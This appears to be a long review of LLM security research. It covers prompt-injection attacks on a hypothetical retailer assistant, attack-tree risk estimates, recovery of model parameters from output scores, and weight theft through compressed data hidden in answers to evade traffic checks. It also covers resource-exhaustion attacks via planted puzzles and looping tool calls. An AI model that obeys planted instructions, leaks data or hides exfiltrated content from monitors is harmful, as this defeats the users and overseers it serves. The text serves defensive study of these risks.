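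Damianakis and Psounis point out that safety training also includes few encoded or reworded examples, so obfuscation may get an attack past the model's learned refusals as well as a separate filter. If obfuscation is useful only for getting past defences, it should be more common where attackers face them, and it was. It appeared in 69 per cent of a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with live defences, but in only 5 per cent of the benchmark templates. Most contest submissions failed, however, so these figures show how often attackers tried obfuscation, not how often it worked.

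A business-logic bypass can succeed even when all of a model's safety refusals work. The security company Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé so that a screening program will favour it. Recommending a candidate is not forbidden, so the model has no reason to refuse. Likewise, a model that refused every harmful request would still pay the customer who has the old toaster.

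Context overloading can weaken a model's instructions or exhaust computing resources. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) write in *Attack Atlas* that excess tokens, such as a long series of examples, can put a model into a vulnerable state. In *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) classify prompts that take unusual computing effort as attacks on availability. A cap on message length helps against both effects. Extra servers keep replies fast but don't stop the model from neglecting its instructions. Neither measure reduces the computation needed to answer a short message that asks for many thousands of lines.

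### What the surrounding software allows

The parameter column is empty because the model cannot read its own parameters. Inference software loads them from storage, uses them to calculate the next token and returns text. It never puts them into the model's input, and the model cannot open a file by itself. Derner and colleagues include model extraction among prompt-based attacks, but extraction relies on a large number of answers, which can all be ones the model was meant to give.

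Getting into the back end through text usually requires a program that acts on what the model outputs. Palo Alto Networks warns that applications which execute commands supplied by a model are open to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands of his choice on someone else's machine. The retailer's application recognises only two requests, the lookup and the refund. If the model outputs a command to copy files, the customer sees an odd line in the chat and nothing else happens. (A crafted input might also trigger an ordinary bug in the inference software, as it might in any program that handles text from strangers.)

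*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing the risks of a particular deployment. Its example is an agent with far wider reach, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web and send messages. In the example, a developer runs a booking website alone and lets the agent answer customers' emails. The paper argues that injected instructions run with whatever capabilities the surrounding program provides, much as injected code does. An attacker could therefore reach the source code, the database passwords and the customers' bookings.

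Even so, model parameters are not among the seven assets they list, presumably because the developer rents the model through an API. Someone with full control of the developer's computer would find the API key, but not the model. The column would no longer be empty if a company ran such an agent on the machines that store a model's parameters, because a jailbreak or a planted instruction could then be a step towards copying them.

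### Published mappings from technique to impact

Palo Alto Networks sorts prompt attacks into four categories by impact. Goal hijacking, which redirects a model from its intended task, corresponds to undesired behaviour. Information leakage, which includes exposure of the system prompt and memorised data, corresponds to unauthorised access. Infrastructure attack covers both runaway cost, which disrupts service, and remote code execution, which gives access to the machines and would not be stopped by a spending cap. Guardrail bypass is often only a step towards another outcome, since the company says it lets attackers misuse plug-in permissions or generate toxic content. No category covers the loss of parameters, which is consistent with the empty column.

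Palo Alto Networks' white paper *Securing GenAI* classifies techniques separately and maps them to the four impacts. It lists three problems for agents and links two of them, corrupted memory and direct misuse of tools, to two impacts each. It puts attacks that use a large number of examples under guardrail bypass. Context overloading therefore falls under two of its headings, depending on whether the long text weakens the rules or uses up the resources.

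Derner and colleagues wanted mutually exclusive categories, so they gave each type of attack one target. They also tied each attack on the user or the model to one of three security properties, while attacks on third parties can affect any of the three. They classify prompt injection as an attack on integrity, but in their demonstration ChatGPT disclosed details of a politician's private life, which looks more like a loss of confidentiality. They allow for more complicated cases by chaining attacks. In their example, an attacker uses a model to gather information about a company's key people and to write a phishing email to one of them, then breaks into the company after that person believes the email.

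An undated article by the security firm Sophos uses STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of threat. It classifies prompt injection as spoofing and tampering in its table, but as spoofing and information disclosure in its text. Such inconsistencies are hard to avoid when one technique has several effects. The master's thesis *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) starts from what the owner could lose and maps thirteen classes of attack to seven assets. It lists model parameters as a separate asset, which makes their loss harder to overlook.

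Such mappings are hard to compare because many mix methods with goals. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that 709, nearly half, described something other than how the attack text was built, such as its goal or the way it reached the model. They deliberately left goals out of their own taxonomy, so it cannot be used to determine which outcome an attack leads to.

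### A refund as an attack tree

An attack tree starts from a harm and branches down into the ways of causing it. Some branches require every step to succeed, and others require only one of several. Suppose a system prompt limits refunds to £50, and a customer who wants £400 back for a working coffee machine sends a disguised instruction to ignore the limit. For the attack to succeed, the filter must miss the message, the model must request the refund, and the tool must pay it. The tool has no limit of its own, but the payment provider's fraud check stops half of such payments. All the probabilities below are invented.

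| Step | As built | With a better filter | With a hard limit in the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses the message | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The model requests the refund, if the filter missed the message | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The tool pays, if the model requests the refund | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three happen | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each probability after the first is conditional on the step before. This matters because the messages that get past a filter differ from those it blocks. For example, a heavy disguise may fool the filter but also garble the request. If the model would comply with 40 per cent of all attack messages but only 20 per cent of those that get through, multiplying by 0.4 instead of 0.2 would double the answer to 0.06.

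The better filter cuts the risk per attempt to a third, but the customer can try again. If attempts are independent, thirty give him about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success with the original filter, and he needs about ninety for the same chance with the better one. Blocking his account after a few failures might help more than either filter.

Measures applied to the model itself also tend to reduce the risk without removing it. When Karagjaur tried public jailbreak prompts on an open model, switching on the model's safety measure reduced the share of applicable prompts that produced harmful output from 78 to 70 per cent.

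A hard limit, such as a refund tool that rejects anything above £50, makes the third probability zero. The product of the probabilities is then also zero, even if there is no filter and the model does whatever anyone asks. But if the tool checks each payment separately, eight refunds of £50 add up to the same £400, so it should check the total for the order. The retailer also has to close other routes to the money, such as gift vouchers.

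The toaster belongs on a separate branch. The filter misses an honest-looking message with a probability close to 1, and a better filter barely changes the result. A £50 limit doesn't help either if the toaster cost £35, but a date check in the tool would reduce the branch's probability to zero.

### Customer data as the outcome

Suppose the retailer's staff also use the assistant, and their version has permission to open every order and send email. A dishonest courier writes a delivery note that instructs the assistant to send customers' addresses to an outsider. When a member of staff asks for a summary of late deliveries, the assistant's lookup retrieves the note. The input filter checks only what people type into the chat, so it doesn't inspect the note.

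The model follows the note with an invented probability of 0.2. The lookup then releases the addresses with probability 1, since staff are entitled to see them. Finally, the data must leave the company, which can happen in two ways. The assistant may email the addresses, which works with probability 0.5, or it may put them into a web link in its reply that the employee's chat program loads automatically, which works with probability 0.4. If the two are independent, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so at least one works with probability 0.7. The whole chain has a probability of 0.2 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.14.

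If the retailer restricts email to approved addresses, data can still leave through the link, so the figure falls only to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. It falls to zero when the retailer blocks both routes. Alternatively, the application could reduce the assistant's rights to the courier's as soon as the note enters the text, as David C's principle requires. The lookup would then return only what the courier could already see, but the employee might not get her summary.

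Van hamme and colleagues find the same pattern in their booking example, where a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment to obtain other customers' records. They rate the risk at 9, the top of their scale. Blocking network access for the agent's commands leaves it at 9, because data can still leave through emails and automatically loaded images. Combining a list of approved recipients with the removal of suspicious links lowers it to 3. The likelihood of a successful injection stays high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails.

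The method also applies to accidents. In one example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than ninety days old, and the model writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid". Customers with paid bookings receive cancellation notices, and the payment program attempts refunds. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces this risk from 6 to 3, but the agent can then no longer cancel anything, so having a person confirm each change may be more practical.

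### Where the probabilities would come from

Neither 0.03 nor 0.14 is an estimate for a real retailer. Van hamme and colleagues avoid such figures and have experts rate likelihood as low, moderate or high. They take the highest rating where an attacker has a choice of routes, and the lowest where several things must all succeed. Applied to the invented figures for the courier's note, this rule would give 0.2 both before and after the retailer restricted email, so it would miss the improvement. They acknowledge that it can also underestimate risk when several moderate routes combine. However, coarse ratings avoid making a guess look more precise than it is.

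*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* also relies on judgement. It rates each harm's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two, so a misdiagnosis rated 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact scores 20. Other assessors might rate its likelihood 3, which would lower the score to 15 and could change where it ranks among the harms.

Measured success rates are better than guesses but do not transfer easily to other settings. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2 per cent of distinct submissions to two contests succeeded. The retailer could not use 0.02 as its own rate, because its model, tools and attackers all differ from those in the contests. Attackers also adapt, so a filter that missed 30 per cent of last year's messages may miss far more of next year's. Rawat and colleagues write that high success rates for specialised attacks can misrepresent the risk if nobody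 uses those attacks against real systems.

The tree also leaves out how often attackers try. At a probability of 0.03 per attempt, ten attempts a year would produce about one wrongful refund every three years, and ten thousand would produce about three hundred a year. And the tree contains only the branches its author thought of. The retailer can at least establish the zero for the hard limit by testing the refund tool, without knowing anything about the attackers.

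## Laboratory experiments on stealing model parameters

No message from a shopper can make the retailer's assistant output the model's parameters, so experiments on stealing them start from an account on the developer's API or a foothold on the developer's servers. "Model theft" can mean copying the file that holds the parameters, working out part of the parameters from the model's outputs without access to the file, or training a new model to imitate the outputs, which is called distillation. Only the first two leak parameters. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on rented models, likewise separates exact extraction of parameters from imitation of a model's behaviour.

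The developer's losses also depend on how much of the model an attacker obtains. An attacker with the complete file can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and ignore any limits the developer placed on its use, whereas a small part of the parameters, once inferred, is not enough to run anything.

### Distillation

Suppose a rival company wants a cheap model that answers questions about returns. It writes 50,000 typical questions, sends them to the developer's model through a paid account and saves the answers. It then trains its own small model on the questions and answers. Each training step slightly changes the small model's parameters to make the saved answer a more likely response to its question. Eventually the small model answers new questions about returns much as the developer's model does.

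*JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, Model Leeching, in which Birch and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller model, on ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on one task. RoBERTa-Large already had its own parameters, arranged differently from ChatGPT's, so the training could pass on ChatGPT's behaviour but not its parameter values. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), models distilled through queries typically perform much worse than the originals.

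Distillation is hard to prevent because an imitator trains its model on ordinary answers, which the developer has to give its customers. The developer can cap the number of queries per account, but an imitator can open more accounts. The developer can also watermark the answers by giving their wording a faint statistical pattern that a model trained on them may pick up. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used watermarks to detect such imitation afterwards. A watermark would not stop the copying, but it could help a developer that suspects a competitor of distilling its model, as some developers have.

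### How output scores reveal parameters

A language model chooses each token in two last steps. It first computes a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, whose length is the hidden dimension. It then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to get a list of scores *z*, one for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*

The scores, or logits, determine each token's probability. *W* is the model's last layer and is part of its parameters. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192.

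This difference in size reveals the hidden dimension. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden dimension is two, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state of (2, 1) then produces the scores (2, 1, 3), and a hidden state of (1, 4) produces (1, 4, 5). A third hidden state, (3, 5), produces (3, 5, 8), which is the sum of the first two lists. For any prompt, the third score is the sum of the other two, so every list is a combination of the same two lists. The number of independent lists is called the rank of the collection. Here the rank is two, the same as the hidden dimension, and an outsider can calculate it from the scores alone.

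With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of different prompts and stacks the score lists into a matrix. The matrix's rank cannot exceed the hidden dimension, and with enough prompts the two are normally equal. Because computers round their results, however, no list is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. These values are large for the real directions and tiny for those that come only from rounding, so the attacker finds the hidden dimension by counting the values before the sharp drop.

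In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this on six models with published parameters. Their count of dimensions was correct to within one for five of the models. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757.

The same calculation also recovers *W*, but only as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix. Doubling every number in *W* and halving every number in *h*, for example, leaves the scores unchanged. Matching changes to *h* can also cancel many other changes to *W*, so the basic attack does not reveal which version the developer stores.

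### The 2024 attack on production models

Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores. Some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and some let customers raise or lower the score of any token, a setting called logit bias. When an API offered both features, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the complete lists. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed the hidden dimensions they found.

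| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage. For the other three models, they estimated the cost of extraction instead, to avoid exposing the parameters. After allowing for the unknown scrambling, the recovered parameters differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average.

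This was parameter leakage, but of only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The hidden dimension is a feature of the model's design rather than a parameter, but it gives a rough idea of the model's size. OpenAI asked them not to publish the dimension for the two GPT-3.5 models. In the same month, however, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness and estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo to be about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000.

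Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. The attack is about ten times cheaper with both features than with logit bias alone, so the restriction made it more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its models were not vulnerable.

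Developers have since withdrawn more of the scores. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used twenty log-probabilities to infer the number format in which a model computes its scores. This reveals no parameters either. The post about that work, *precision extraction*, adds that current frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer expose log-probabilities. If so, the cheap form of the 2024 attack is mostly no longer possible.

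### Attempts to recover more

Carlini and colleagues also described a way to remove some of the scrambling from the last layer, but had no efficient method for doing it. Most language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the final multiplication, so all possible hidden states lie on a sphere. *W* stretches that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. An attacker who works out the ellipse's exact shape learns *W* up to a rotation, and this result is much closer to the stored version.

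Finlayson and colleagues later did this for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the price of the queries by slightly more than eight and the computing time by 64. They estimate that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they extrapolate that the calculation would take thousands of years, but warn against taking this too literally.

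Nobody appears to have extended the attack to the layer below. The earlier layers include steps that are not simple multiplications, so their outputs are not mixtures of a few basic lists. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because many different sets of parameters in the lower layer produce the same outputs. In a toy model, 87.5 per cent of one matrix in that layer could vary without changing any score. The paper is a short note by an independent researcher, and it leaves open whether the result holds for realistic models. But it suggests a limit that does not depend on the attacker's budget, because an attacker cannot infer a parameter from outputs that it never affects.

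A developer that wants to keep offering scores can add noise to them. Simple random noise fails because an attacker can send the same prompt many times and average the results. Boyle and colleagues therefore derive the noise from a secret key and the hidden state, so that it differs between prompts but stays the same when a prompt is repeated. Before adding the noise, they reshape the scores to keep the most likely tokens in the right order.

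With varying noise, this method stopped every attack tested from finding the hidden dimension of Mistral-7B, an open model. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 57.8 to 56.6 per cent. A version with constant noise kept slightly more accuracy but failed, because one attack put the hidden dimension at roughly 3,600, fairly close to the true 4,096. The varying-noise version may also fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. On average, it moves about half of the total probability from some tokens to others. A customer who only wants the answer might not notice, but one who uses the probabilities to judge the model's confidence would get misleading figures.

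### Copying the file

Brown and colleagues study an attacker who wants to steal all of a model's parameters and already controls a server that runs it. The attacker can read the unencrypted parameters but has no physical access to the server, so cannot carry them out on a drive. Because the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker must hide the parameters inside ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. Stealing a large model this way could take months, and the longer the theft takes, the more likely the developer is to notice.

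Compressing a model's parameters shortens the time needed to steal them. A thief can accept a compressed model that works badly at first and repair it later, whereas developers, who often compress models to make them run faster, need them to work immediately. Brown and colleagues split the parameters into small groups and replace each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, so that the attacker has to send out only the pattern's number. They then repeat the process on the remaining errors. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate parameters from the patterns and trains the model further to restore its performance.

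The table gives their results on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compression factors are based on an assumed 16 bits per parameter in the original.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
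| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at fourteenfold compression, which the paper rounds up to sixteenfold. Repairing it took one billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 per cent of what the original training used. A model with random parameters given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the stolen parameters.

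The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. But its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, so the comparison does not show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that they are easier to compress. They found that the parameters of Llama-3-70B stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, but they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Their test scores therefore do not fully support their claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". Fourteenfold is the strongest compression at which a model kept nearly all of its measured ability.

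### How long the theft takes

The time needed to remove a model is

*T* = size / (compression ratio × permitted rate)

where the permitted rate is the speed at which data can leave without being blocked or noticed. As a worked example with invented figures, take a parameter file of 1 terabyte and a permitted rate of 1 megabyte per second. Without compression, *T* is one million seconds, or about 11.6 days. With sixteenfold compression it is 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours. A security team that reviews its traffic logs once a week would probably see the slow theft in progress, but could easily miss the fast one.

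Brown and colleagues use a more detailed version of this formula for a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, the assumed size of GPT-4. The permitted rate depends on the number of fake accounts, how much output each receives, and the share of that output that can carry hidden data. The table uses the upper end of their ranges for the number of accounts (200,000) and the share of output (a tenth), with 32-fold compression.

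| Daily output per account | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending one image a day shortens the theft more than compressing the model 32-fold does. This suggests keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and producing images and speech elsewhere, a simple defence that Brown and colleagues also mention. The 32-fold figure is also optimistic for the thief, because it exceeds the strongest compression in the MMLU tests, which already lowered the small model's score by eight points.

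Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. At that rate, a thief who needs 118 days to steal the uncompressed model escapes notice 89 per cent of the time. If the daily chance were 5 per cent, the same thief would succeed only about 0.2 per cent of the time without compression, but 83 per cent of the time with it. Compression therefore matters most when the developer is fairly good at detecting intruders. A constant daily chance is a simplification. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how extra activity by the attacker might attract attention, and that someone might notice the computing power used to compress a huge model on the victim's own servers.

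These probabilities all assume that the attacker already controls the server. The study deliberately leaves out how the attacker gained control, so it cannot show how often such break-ins occur. If one developer in ten suffers a break-in, an 83 per cent chance of getting the file out means an overall risk of 8.3 per cent. If one in a thousand does, the overall risk is 0.083 per cent. Experts have estimated the likelihood of a break-in, but no laboratory experiment can measure it. An attacker who can physically remove a drive containing the parameters does not need the network.

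### Slowing or tracing a copy

The most direct defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Customers need their answers, but text compresses much better than parameters, so a developer could compress the answers and set a tighter limit. The limit has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing. With sixteenfold compression, the terabyte file in the example shrinks to 62.5 gigabytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would delay the thief by less than a week.

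A developer can also check whether the answers contain hidden data. Filters that look for long strings of numbers are easy to evade, because an attacker can turn the numbers into words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to check how the model chose each token. A model picks tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate secure server can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have produced the same answer. An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens. Small rounding differences can change the result of the repeated calculation, and the attacker can hide data only within those differences.

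In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this defence left an attacker with less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity for hidden data. For a 1-terabyte model on a system that sends out about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that it would lengthen the theft from one day to over 200. Sixteenfold compression would cut 200 days to 12.5, so the two estimates need to be considered together. They are less clear about false alarms, giving a rate below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. For a service that answers millions of questions a day, the difference could determine whether anyone has time to investigate the alarms.

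Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the parameters themselves. One, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another regularly alters the stored parameters without changing the outputs, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. This is possible because different parameters can produce the same outputs, which is also why the output attack cannot recover the exact last layer. But an attacker can undo much of the change mathematically. In their test, one recovered layer worked again after a little retraining, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

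They prefer the third, a forensic watermark, which hides a code in the parameters to record when and where that copy was stored. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the code perfectly after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. That is far fewer than the billion tokens used to repair the compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Like a watermark in answers, it can help to trace a theft but cannot prevent one.

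### Side channels and confidential computing

Side-channel attacks infer information about a model from signals such as the hardware's timing or power use. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which an attacker sharing a server with a model recovered the sizes of all the model's hidden layers. *JudgeStealer* mentions another, in which researchers recorded traces from devices such as Nvidia's small Jetson computers and used them to predict which family of model was running. Both experiments revealed information about a model's design but did not recover its parameters.

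Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controls the rest of the server should then be unable to read the parameters. This would remove the starting point that Brown and colleagues assume, but they leave hardware security out of their calculations, so they do not measure how well it works. Some side channels could remain, since the processor still takes time and uses power. Confidential computing also has no effect on distillation or inference from output scores, which use only the answers the developer sends to its customers.

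## Laboratory experiments on exhausting an AI service

Exhausting an AI service requires much less access than stealing its parameters. An ordinary customer account, or control of a document that the model will read, can be enough. Attackers traditionally overload a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), explains that an attacker on an AI system can instead send a normal number of ordinary-looking requests that each need an unusual amount of work. Limiting the number of requests will often fail to stop this kind of attack.

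### Why one request costs more than another

The model first processes the input, partly by comparing every token with the others. Doubling the length of a customer's message quadruples the number of comparisons.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly ten times as long as one of 100, even if the question is short.

The server stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows with every token, and the server frees it when the answer is finished. A longer answer therefore takes up more memory and holds it for longer. If the prompt is short and the answer is ten times as long, its total memory use, measured as memory multiplied by time, is about a hundred times as large.

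Many models also generate reasoning tokens before the answer. The customer usually doesn't see them, but the retailer pays for them, so two identical replies about a kettle can differ greatly in cost.

Finally, each tool call means another run of the model. Developers usually cap the length of a single output, but Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Max Tokens* that an agent that makes *n* calls can generate *n* times the cap. The input also gets longer with each call, which adds computation and may weaken the effect of the model's instructions.

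### A worked queueing example

Suppose the developer has ten servers that each handle one request at a time. Four requests arrive per second and each takes two seconds. (All these figures are invented.) The load is the arrival rate multiplied by the time per request, divided by the number of servers:

4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8

The servers are busy 80 per cent of the time, and any queue that forms in a busy moment clears later. Now suppose that requests arrive at the same rate, but 5 per cent of them take 20 seconds. The mean time becomes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 seconds, and the load becomes 4 × 2.9 / 10 = 1.16. Work now arrives faster than the servers can do it, so the queue keeps growing, by about 33 requests a minute. After ten minutes, a customer with a two-second question has to wait more than a minute and a half. In this example, the queue stops clearing once slightly under 3 per cent of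 requests are long.

Real servers are more complicated because they process requests in batches. A graphics processor (GPU) adds one token to every request in the batch at each step, and when one request finishes, another takes its place. A long request therefore occupies one place in the batch instead of a whole server. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) models capacity as a function of the combined distribution of input and output lengths, the scheduling method and the average time per batch. It also notes that a simple formula is hard to derive because each request uses more memory as it runs.

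There is still a point beyond which the queue cannot clear. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) gives a condition under which the load exceeds capacity and no scheduling method can keep the system stable. The simple example therefore correctly includes such a point, but a developer can't use the example to locate it.

### From sponge examples to hidden reasoning

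In 2020, researchers introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. They increased the energy use of the language models of the time by up to 26 times, partly because the models had to split unfamiliar strings into many tokens. Even random characters took more processing than normal text. On Microsoft's live translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from about a millisecond to six seconds. However, the researchers sent one input at a time, so they measured only the delay to their own requests, not to other users' requests.

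Attackers can waste more computation when a model reasons before answering. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated puzzles in web pages and other material an application might retrieve. The model worked through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answered the user's question as usual. They tested nine models and reported increases in reasoning of up to 46 times.

The multiples can mislead, though. The attack increased the reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 from about 160 to 7,440 on one set of questions, the 46-fold increase, and from 570 to 7,150 on another, only a 13-fold increase. It added a similar number of tokens in both cases, and the first multiple is larger mainly because o1 normally used so few on those questions.

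o1's accuracy on these two sets didn't fall. On harder questions that needed several steps, accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points for some models and rose for others. In a test on coding agents, puzzles planted in a skill file (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) increased reasoning by 2.8 times for Claude Code, 4.3 times for Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode. The resulting programs passed all their tests, so a user who checked only the finished code would not have noticed the extra reasoning.

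Newer models did not resist the attack better. On one set of questions, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, the attacked GPT-5 request cost nearly four times as much as the attacked o3-mini request.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that lead to very long reasoning. The prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens across ten models. But when Kumar and colleagues tried the method on o1, they reported an increase of only 1.12 times. This is weak evidence against *ReasoningBomb*, because they were comparing a rival method with their own and tested it on one older model. Still, the result suggests that an attack's average over ten models is a poor guide to its effect on any one of them.

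### Agents that keep calling tools

Zhou and colleagues altered tools so that each one kept requesting further, wordier calls before it returned its result. They tested six models on 464 questions. The attack raised the average output per question from between 87 and 1,298 tokens, depending on the model and the question set, to between 57,000 and 90,000. The increases ranged from about 65-fold to 658-fold. In 76 to 96 per cent of cases, the agent made the long series of calls and still completed the user's task. Without the attack, it completed the task in 84 to 100 per cent.

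With Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the average rose from 260 tokens to 81,830. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a thousand such questions a day would cost the retailer $818 instead of $2.60. Customers would get correct answers, though slowly, so the retailer might first notice the problem on its bill. Programs that monitored the agents for suspicious or unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks.

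These tests used a simulated agent with one tool per task and fixed tool results. *OverServe* (2026) extends the idea to business processes that involve several tools, and finds that calls a reviewer would accept individually can together waste a lot of resources. One test attack in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) interrupts an agent's tool calls with up to four false timeout errors per task, so that the agent repeats its work. A real fault could have the same effect. If the retailer's order lookup went down for an hour, an assistant with no limit on retries would run up costs the whole time.

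Evidence from deployed agents is scarcer. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw assistant, notes that earlier work provides little such evidence for attacks through third-party skill files.

### When one customer slows down another

A customer who slows only their own request does little harm to others, so Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary work on the same machine during their attack. The speed of that ordinary work fell by 35 to 66 per cent, depending on the model and the question set.

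Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, looked more closely at why this happens. Using vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, they found that batching protected other users well at first. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests came from an attacker seeking long outputs, other users waited only 3 to 6 per cent longer for the first token of their answers.

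This protection failed when the cache memory was full. By default, vLLM adds requests to the batch in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it have to wait, including one-line questions. The server may also interrupt a half-finished answer to free memory and later have to redo some of the work. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the memory close to full, and compared it with an earlier attack, ExtendAttack, that only lengthens outputs. The table shows ordinary users' average wait for the first token.

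| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | Memory attack | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

Each attack cost less than a dollar at the token prices assumed in the paper. The paper describes earlier attacks as largely ineffective against modern servers, but its results are more mixed. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack caused a longer wait than the basic memory attack. Long outputs also use up memory, so batching protects other users only while spare memory remains.

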